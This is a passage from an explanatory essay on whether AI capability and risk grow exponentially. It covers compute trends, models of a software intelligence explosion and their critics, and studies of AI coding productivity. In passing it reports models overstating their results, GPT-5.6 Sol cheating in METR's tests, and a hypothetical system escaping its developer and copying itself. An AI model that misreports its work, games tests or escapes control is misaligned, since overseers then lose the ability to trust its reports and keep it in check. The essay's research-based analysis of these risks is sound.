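| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
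| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |

The figures for training and chips come from Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard and are consistent with each other. If budgets grow 3.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 49% more performance, compute should grow about 5.2-fold. Rising budgets account for about three-quarters of that growth, measured in doublings, and better chips for the rest. Cost growth may have sped up. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated it at 2.4-fold a year since 2016, though for a different set of models.

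Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain entry. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that it improves 3.5-fold a year. An earlier dashboard, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, gives gains equivalent to doubling compute every 5 to 14 months, or 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

Anthropic's costs for computing power and infrastructure were almost $10 billion in the three months to September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, disclosed in its May 2026 prospectus that Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing power under a deal that runs until May 2029. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Total investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year,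 or almost 1% of the world's economic output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### How many more doublings?

Epoch AI's earlier dashboard projected that the largest training runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027. Suppose a run costs $1 billion today and costs and compute keep growing at the rates in the table.

| Years from now | Cost of one run | Compute, compared with today | Doublings of compute |
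|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.5 billion | 5 times | 2.3 |
| 2 | $12 billion | 25 times | 4.6 |
| 3 | $43 billion | 125 times | 7.0 |
| 4 | $150 billion | 625 times | 9.3 |
| 5 | $525 billion | 3,125 times | 11.6 |
| 6 | $1.8 trillion | 15,625 times | 13.9 |

After three years, one run would cost almost as much as all the compute OpenAI is buying in 2026, including compute for experiments and for serving customers. After five years, it would cost more than half of the world's current annual investment in AI. Seven more doublings look affordable for a company whose revenue keeps growing quickly. Eleven or twelve would require an AI industry several times its present size, and fourteen would be unaffordable without enormous economic growth.

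How much progress these doublings would bring depends heavily on the measure. Five years of threefold annual algorithmic progress would add about eight doublings of effective compute to the 11.6 in the table, for a total of just under 20. By OpenAI's original formula, that is about enough to halve the loss once. But if the time horizon kept growing in step with compute, the 11.6 doublings alone would raise it about 3,000-fold, from 40 hours to some 60 years of full-time work. Nobody has tested that relationship on tasks anywhere near that long.

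Lenders have so far been willing to finance the expansion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's data centres and chips, under a plan announced when the company's annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. But Broadcom and Google, which profit from the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses on most of this debt, so the loans show investors' trust in those two firms as well as in Anthropic. On the main chip loan, the largest portion backed by Broadcom pays 5.75% interest, while the portion without its backing, which also ranks lower for repayment, pays 8.5%. The big cloud companies have less spare cash than before, and in June Epoch AI projected that their investment would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

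Electricity sets a limit that borrowing can't remove. OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts. If it kept tripling, it would reach about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt can supply about a million American homes, so OpenAI alone would need enough power for roughly three times the number of homes in the United States. The company's forecast for 2027 already implies slower growth.

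A gigawatt data centre also takes about two years to build, and costs about $38 billion up front. The largest known site has the computing power of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Meta expects to have one equivalent to 3.7 million by January 2028. At that rate the largest site grows little more than twofold a year, so training runs can keep growing fivefold a year only if developers use more of each site, link several sites or train for longer. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

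Chip supply will probably slow progress more generally once the leading companies hold most of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of it at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes 80% in about five years. If their growth then fell to 2.5-fold a year, the current rate for new chips, their compute would double every nine months instead of every five. By Whitfill and colleagues' rule, that would lengthen the doubling time for horizons from 3.6 months to a little over six. Progress would still be exponential, and much faster than most legislatures act.

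To keep up fourfold growth beyond that point, the world would have to more than double its investment in AI every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would pass $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

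## Could AI research speed itself up into a rapid takeoff?

Chips, power plants and data centres take years to build, but a company can start using a better algorithm almost at once. If AI systems took over the search for better algorithms, AI progress might speed up even with no new hardware. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. Whether it could happen depends on how much progress extra research labour brings and how quickly further progress gets harder.

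### The research-productivity model

Most recent work on the question adapts a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let L be the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

The constant δ sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ accounts for the effort lost when people working in parallel repeat one another's work and wait for one another's results. With a λ of 0.6, doubling the labour speeds progress up by only 52%, compared with 100% if λ were 1. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a β of 0.4, each doubling of A slows further progress by 24% unless labour grows.

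Human researchers can therefore sustain a steady rate of progress only if their number keeps growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the staff of the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

Now suppose that AI supplies all the research labour. The amount of labour is then the compute available to run AI researchers, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Ord substitutes L = C × A into the equation, which gives

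growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, only the last term changes. When λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, so growth is super-exponential. When the two are equal, growth is exponential, and when λ is smaller, growth slows.

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4, the larger workforce speeds research up by 52%, while harder problems slow it by 24%. Overall, research gets 15% faster, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. With the values reversed, each doubling takes 15% longer. The table shows how long various gains would take if the first doubling took six months.

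| Gain in efficiency | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 1.9 years | 2.5 years | 3.4 years |
| 1,024-fold | 2.9 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| about 33,000-fold | 3.4 years | 7.5 years | 24 years |
| about a millionfold | 3.6 years | 10 years | 50 years |

The accelerating case reaches a mathematical singularity after just under four years, although in practice a minimum generation time or a ceiling on efficiency would prevent that. The three cases start close together and diverge later. Even in the slowest case, software becomes 32 times as efficient in under three and a half years.

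### Estimates of the two exponents

Researchers can't observe λ or β directly, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β from past data. In the model, when research labour grows steadily, efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of labour. Economists call this ratio the returns to research. A value of 1 separates the accelerating case above, where the ratio is 1.5, from the slowing one, where it is 0.67.

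Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects estimates of this ratio. The best data come from an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition, which measured labour by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, central estimates ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After allowing for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson put the returns for AI research between 0.5 and 2, and called an explosion "at least decently likely".

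In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from the same figure for image recognition and adjust it in five steps.

| Adjustment | Returns to research |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
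| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no new scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns fall by 2030 as the easier gains run out | 1.2 |

The final estimate is 1.2, and cutting it by a sixth would bring it down to the dividing line of 1. Each of the five adjustments changes the estimate by more than a sixth. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the returns and put the chance of acceleration at about 60%.

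Their forecast begins when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that this would speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They give a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

Most of the shorter speed-up comes from the initial jump. At the median values, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before. But a constant eightfold speed-up would still produce eight years of software progress in one year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so they would count this as four years of AI progress.

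The later paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites higher returns, between 1.2 and 1.9, for three areas of AI research. If returns stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Davidson and Eth co-wrote the paper with employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, so it is not an independent check on the earlier work.

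Cunningham and his co-authors, several of them economists, instead ask whether the feedback is strong enough today for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. They calculate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reported gains in engineers' productivity. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, gains of 9% a point would multiply research productivity by a little over three each year, and gains of 15% by about seven. They describe their calculation as back-of-the-envelope, and they think the feedback is getting stronger.

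Better data would narrow these ranges but might not settle the question. Ord points out that when the ratio is close to 1, very small differences can greatly change the outcome, while measurements of AI progress are rough. Returns can also change as software improves, so a ratio above 1 today doesn't guarantee that acceleration will last.

### The case against an explosion

The fullest philosophical critique is Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*. It disputes the claim that self-improving machines will keep improving at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence and objects only to the growth that is supposed to follow. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that its defenders have not supplied it.

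**Good ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. Adjusted for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law held between 1971 and 2014 only because research effort on chips rose eighteenfold. Thorstad adds that using AI researchers would not help, because the problems are just as hard whoever works on them.

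The research-productivity model already includes this difficulty as β. A rapid takeoff depends on whether the growing AI workforce outweighs it, and the history of chips suggests that it can. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled about four times. That implies returns of about 5, well above the dividing line. If chips could have done the work of chip researchers, Moore's law might have sped up until the time needed to build factories limited it.

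Thorstad's evidence is a stronger objection to the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom inferred that a system becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent, and in his model intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He based the inference on the assumption that computers had improved at a steady exponential rate under roughly constant research effort, but effort rose eighteenfold. Thorstad also objects to the model with fixed exponents, because returns measured over a few decades may not hold over many further orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden accept this, and in their simulations returns fall with every doubling.

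**Bottlenecks limit the overall speedup.** If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar example in which training a model involves two steps that use equal compute. If AI improves only one of them, total compute can never fall by more than half. They expect such bottlenecks to produce "growth spurts" that stall.

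Supporters reply that people could concentrate on whatever AI still did badly, and that the bottlenecks would shrink as AI learned those tasks too. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the bottlenecks, but they concede that nobody knows which tasks will be hard to automate. Thorstad's argument is strong if some tasks stay that way for years, but even his own example allows a tenfold speed-up, which would still be alarming.

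Training time is one such bottleneck, since a large training run can last three months or more. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. A thirtyfold gain, for instance, could allow a run that took a third of the time and still used ten times the effective compute. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation, the chance of compressing three years of progress into one changed by about one percentage point.

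**Physical and financial limits constrain hardware growth.** Faster circuits need more energy and risk overheating, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. A software explosion would not need to overcome these limits because it would use existing chips.

Software improvement has limits too, but it is uncertain where they are. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research would take 10^28 operations, compared with about 10^24 for all the learning in a human lifetime. Matching human efficiency would therefore be a ten-thousandfold improvement. They add further gains from better data and better learning methods, and conclude that software could improve by a factor of between 10^6 and 10^16. They admit that much of that range is guesswork. The comparison with human learning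 gives some reason to expect room for a burst of progress, but none of this shows that growth could continue as far as the argument of Thorstad's opponents requires.

**Performance rises more slowly than computing power.** Over fifty years, the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold, but Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved at best linearly.

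Elo ratings in chess and Go are logarithmic, which weakens this evidence. The research-productivity model also avoids the problem by measuring efficiency instead of intelligence. It requires AI researchers to become more numerous or faster, but not necessarily cleverer. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion", or a "labour explosion". But a million more researchers of the same ability would not amount to a godlike intellect, so anyone who predicts one still has to answer Thorstad's objection.

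### Would a shortage of compute stop it?

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as to run on. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers, they would have to share the chips it already had.

How much this matters depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. Davidson and Houlden assume that research input is L^α × E^(1−α), where L is labour, E is compute for experiments and α is 0.5. With E fixed, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research input only tenfold, and progress accelerates only if αλ exceeds β. Their median values are 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so αλ is 0.3, slightly above β. They say they know of no good evidence for the value of λ.

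Their formula also assumes that extra labour always helps to some extent. If each experiment needed a fixed amount of both labour and compute, labour beyond that amount would add nothing. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure which assumption fits AI companies better, using changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

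The result depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Small experiments might miss methods that work only at large scale. Past researchers also had new easy discoveries to make each time hardware grew.

On the other side, better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and companies can often extrapolate from small models to large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Eth and Davidson also expect AI researchers to waste less compute by catching errors early, stopping failed runs and choosing experiments more carefully. Researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* thought a tenfold cut in their compute would slow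 them by only 40%. But that is an opinion about doing the same work with less compute, and it is little evidence of what a thousand times more researchers could do with the same amount.

Companies could help settle this by publishing how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI labour. A more direct test would hold compute fixed, vary the number of AI researchers, and measure how quickly they improved a training method at small and large scales. Until someone does this, a shortage of compute is probably the strongest reason to doubt a software-only takeoff.

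### What AI researchers could do in 2026

AI's share of research work has risen quickly. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, with people supervising only at a high level. Chan and colleagues cite a figure of about 1% for March. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate depends partly on how accurately Claude judges its own contributions.

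It also measures a share of the work, not the speed of progress. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 35% faster. If AI did 90%, research would go ten times as fast. The last tasks to be automated therefore matter much more than the first, and they may well be the hardest. METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved twice as fast in the year to October is closer to what the takeoff model needs, but compute also grew over that period.

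Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested invention more directly. Models had to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

This is good evidence that those two models could not replace the researchers behind that method. But it concerns a single discovery, and a company could run many more attempts. Two newer models came closer without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results are weaker evidence about their ability to invent.

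Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), tested AI agents on whole research projects. The agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Unlike coding tests, the study measured whether the finished research persuades an expert. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed.

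AI did much better in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues. In small open models, AI agents at Anthropic reduced all ten measurable failures they targeted, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But the agents had a clear score to improve, and the study does not show that the methods would work on frontier models or that agents could have identified the failures themselves.

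A clear score seems to help, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI's task had one too. AI may be better at adjusting known kinds of method than at finding new ones. Cunningham and colleagues say it is possible that only "narrow" abilities will accelerate, with AI getting rapidly better at optimising algorithms while its usefulness elsewhere grows much more slowly.

These results show how much research labour AI can supply, but they don't give values for λ or β, the exponents that describe what happens to progress once AI supplies nearly all of that labour. Even with complete automation, progress could slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough. And models that now fail tests of invention could pass them within a year or two, as they have with many other tasks.

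### Dangerous growth without a takeoff

The exponential-risk view expects AI's capability and potential for harm to grow exponentially with or without a singularity, so it doesn't depend on λ exceeding β. For the view to hold, AI must become dangerously capable before governments have prepared, and growth in compute and ordinary algorithmic progress might be enough for that. Thorstad observes that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an intelligence explosion. A legislature that needs several years to pass each law would still find twenty years of such growth hard to manage.

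Research could also slow down yet remain fast by any ordinary standard. Eth and Davidson consider returns of 0.7, below the dividing line, and suppose that software first doubles in a month and that each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in just under a year, a gain they compare very roughly with the current annual gain from software and hardware together. The slowdown would come after AI had become capable of doing all AI research.

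Doubts about a takeoff weaken some predictions. Thorstad argues that without a takeoff, it is harder to show that a single AI system could dominate the world, that it would have the power to destroy humanity, and that anyone needs to act now. Worries about cyberattacks or mass unemployment don't depend on one system dominating the world. But to justify acting now, they still need evidence that the danger is near, because a distant danger would leave time to learn more first.

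A rapid takeoff would make the case for early preparation much stronger. Over the three years a law might take to pass, capability would grow about 4,000-fold if it doubled every three months, compared with eightfold if it doubled every year. Chan and colleagues add that people who no longer did the research would have less chance to notice problems in the systems it produced, and would eventually lose some of the expertise needed to notice them. A company a few months ahead of its rivals could also gain a very large lead, because a few months would bring as much progress as years did at the old pace.

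## How fast capability turns into effects on society

The exponential-risk view assumes that new AI capabilities affect society quickly, with or without a takeoff. The main challenge to this premise is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades. They expect AI to keep improving but argue that its effects depend on people and organisations, which change slowly.

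### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of that use through society, which may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law.

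Invention is the least constrained, but researchers still need hardware and money, and they tend to crowd around popular ideas, as they did when the field neglected neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument would hold even if progress in methods sped up enormously.

Turning a new AI capability into a product is slower than developing the capability, because a product has to work outside the laboratory. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, took a few hours to learn chess by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving and more driving supplies data for better software. That loop has taken over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous, so developers could expand only gradually. Firms also have a lot of unwritten knowledge, so developers may have to repeat the learning process in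 each industry, or even each firm.

Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. To show why caution makes sense, they describe a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly relied on a diagnosis already made, which a tool meant to give early warning can't have.

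This is a good reason for hospitals to adopt such tools slowly, but they don't always do so. Hospitals were already using Epic's tool when its faults were discovered, so caution can't always be relied on to slow adoption.

The main example of diffusion is electrification. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station, electric motors had barely affected measured productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too.

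### What changed by November 2026

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sets out a later version of this position. It charts people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. AI executives who predict a century of progress in a few years and some of the industry's strongest critics take only the power seriously. People who want to protect existing professions and rules take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and his co-authors take both seriously and think too few others do.

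| Question | 2025 essay | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How fast will capability grow? | Rapid recent advances, but possible slowdowns; the speed has little bearing on the argument | It will keep improving quickly |
| Could AI research speed itself up? | A gradual increase in automation is more likely than a sudden break | Serious enough to measure regularly, as an early warning |
| What sets the pace of social change? | People, organisations and institutions | The same |
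| How long will it take? | Decades | The four theses that open the piece give no figure |
| What does society need to do? | Keeping control of AI requires no drastic policies | Adapting to AI requires "dramatic institutional change" |

The 2025 essay already accepted that capability would probably keep increasing indefinitely, so the concession about capability is smaller than it looks. The last row shows a bigger shift, although keeping control of AI and adapting to it are different goals. The 2025 essay presented the slowness of institutions as mostly reassuring. In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues also see it as a problem, and they want to fix part of it. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so they ask how regulators could make testing faster, perhaps by using more computer simulation. If such reforms succeed, AI's effects will arrive sooner than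 the history of electricity suggests.

The new forecast, that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than capability does, is also harder to test. It could be consistent with almost any pace, whereas a prediction that change will take decades is wrong if the change comes in five years.

Both sides now expect capability to grow quickly, but they still disagree about what will follow. This fits the argument in *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is really about how technological change works. The two camps, which the paper calls "transformationalists" and "skeptics", disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and what path technology follows over the long run. The historian Henry Adams was an early transformationalist. In the 1900s he extrapolated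 from the doubling rate of coal extraction to technology in general, and later to thought itself. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor would largely agree with this diagnosis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that the core of their thesis is its account of cause and effect between AI and society, not any particular prediction. They also pointed to Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*. In 2021 he predicted the next few years of technical progress very accurately but, as he later conceded, got the social effects wrong. So technical expertise may be a poor basis for predicting social effects.

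But there is more room for evidence than Fisher and Severini allow. Researchers can measure how much of a gain in capability carries through to a finished product. Programming is the best place to look, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record most of what they do.

### From written code to working software

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. Developers could spend as much as they liked on AI tools. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

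To find out how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same over those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising with use, to 46% above the starting level. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, for users and non-users alike. AI may have caused some of that too, for example through automated code review, so the total effect of AI is between a 1.5-fold and a 2.09-fold increase. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, which adds to the uncertainty.

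Developers' output grew much more slowly than their use of AI. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on the main tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856, doubling about every two months. Pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold over the same period, a pace that would double them in about a year.

Better models made no clear difference either. METR's estimated time horizon more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but AI users' lead over non-users did not grow after either release. This is weak evidence because only 36 developers still worked without AI after the second release, and the comparison would miss any benefit that reached everyone at once.

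Code review became the bottleneck because the company's developers produced about three times as many pull requests as before, while the number of people reviewing them grew only by half. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, so there was probably no sudden drop in quality, although this measure would miss defects that nobody had found yet.

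Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts a human bottleneck of this kind. But the company avoided much of it within months by removing people from part of the process. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in their 2025 essay that if a person must approve every AI decision, the approval tends to become a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. At this company, the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled.

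In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied the whole path from writing code to releasing software. Their data covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, between 2022 and 2026. They matched each new user of an AI tool with a developer who had been about equally active in the same week one year earlier. They avoided same-year comparisons because many developers who appeared not to use AI were using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete code as a developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

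| Activity | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times the level without AI |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. If both inputs have equal weight, which is a simplification, then

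output = (½A^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

Here A is the material coming from the previous stage and H is human work, and both start at 1. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A grows tenfold, output rises by 26%, and further increases add almost nothing. So if the amount AI writes grows exponentially while human work stays the same, the amount a company ships levels off.

The plateau lasts only as long as people do the later work. If AI can write, review and release software, H grows too. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks, and the company that He and colleagues studied had already begun to hand its reviewing over to AI.

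A larger set of firms shows the same bottleneck. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains only partly carried over to software output or employment. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

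Even a released program has no effect until someone uses it. Demirer and colleagues examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study excludes software that companies build for their own use, so it could miss an important part of AI's effect.

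### Fast uptake, slower effects

People and companies have adopted AI much faster than software releases have grown. He et al. cite a 2026 survey in which over 70% of developers reported using AI every day. Shopify expects every employee to use AI effectively, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. At the company in the study, AI's share of pull requests rose from almost none to about 90% in little more than a year. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts about 1.1 million public GitHub files named AGENTS.md and 870,000 named CLAUDE.md, which contain instructions for coding agents.

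The public took up AI quickly too. By August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that trying a chatbot is much cheaper than buying a computer. Most people also used AI rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures predate today's coding agents and are probably far too low for late 2026. Even so, counting users exaggerates AI's economic effect if most of them use it only occasionally.

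The historian Lee Vinsel said in November 2026 that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". That may be true of most users, but some effects come from individual use and don't require any organisation to change. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention AI companions and "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions chatbots may encourage, as effects that surprised most observers. The election manipulation many people had predicted did not happen.

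### When one user is enough

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI produces its benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when developers build it. They see a long chain of causes between a gain in capability and its effect on society, with many points where people can intervene. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system.

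Their argument is weakest for harms that a single user can cause, because a criminal needs only one copy of a model. Unreliable AI is also more useful to an attacker than to a hospital, which could not use a tool that failed 95% of the time. Suppose an attacker can afford 50 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

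Some limits still apply. Making a physical weapon requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and AI can't supply all of these. But an attack on a computer system may need only the model and an internet connection.

Slow diffusion can even increase this kind of danger. An attacker can start using a new model immediately, while a bank or hospital has to find the weaknesses in its own systems, then test and install fixes without interrupting its work. The organisational delays that give workers time to adjust also leave these systems exposed for longer.

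A system inside a laboratory may affect society without any outside users. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests did no damage, but it did not depend on a customer adopting the system. A far more capable system that escaped from its developer's computers and copied itself would also bypass firms' slow adoption of new products.

The 2025 essay mentions a similar case, in which an agent escapes from an obscure company, and treats it as misalignment (an AI system acting against its makers' intentions). The essay excludes military AI, where a single government might be the only user that matters.

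The laboratory case refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that harm requires deployment only if a developer running a model on its own computers doesn't count as deployment. If it does count, their claim holds, but running the model may be the only step between capability and harm. Under either definition, nobody can assume that the effects will take decades, as they did with electrification.

Kapoor and colleagues partly accept this for outside users. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when dangerous people have access to such models. Institutions could change slowly, as they forecast, even if capability spreads very quickly to individual attackers.

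## Does risk rise with capability?

Even if criminals get a new model at once, they may do little extra harm with it, because it may not help them much or their targets may have improved too. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of reasons people give for not worrying about AI, call it evident that "danger only compounds" as machines grow more sophisticated. But danger depends on two other quantities:

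risk = probability × severity

If an attack has a 1% chance of happening in a given year and would cost $500 million, the risk is $5 million a year. Better AI might double both the chance and the cost, which would quadruple the risk. If it doubled the chance while better backups halved the cost, the risk would stay the same.

The table compares four simple models of how capability could lead to harm.

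| Model | Assumption | Risk if capability doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional harm | Doubling capability doubles the harm | Doubles every year until it meets a limit |
| Threshold | Harm is impossible below some level of capability | Stays near zero, then jumps |
| Attack and defence | Risk depends on attackers' lead over defenders | Can rise, fall or stay level |
| Rare extreme events | A few disasters cause most of the harm | Can rise for years without affecting the record |

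Small changes in the assumptions have a large effect on how fast harm grows. If harm grew with the square root of capability, it would double every two years instead of every year. If each doubling of capability added a fixed amount of harm, harm would rise by the same amount each year.

### Harm in proportion to capability

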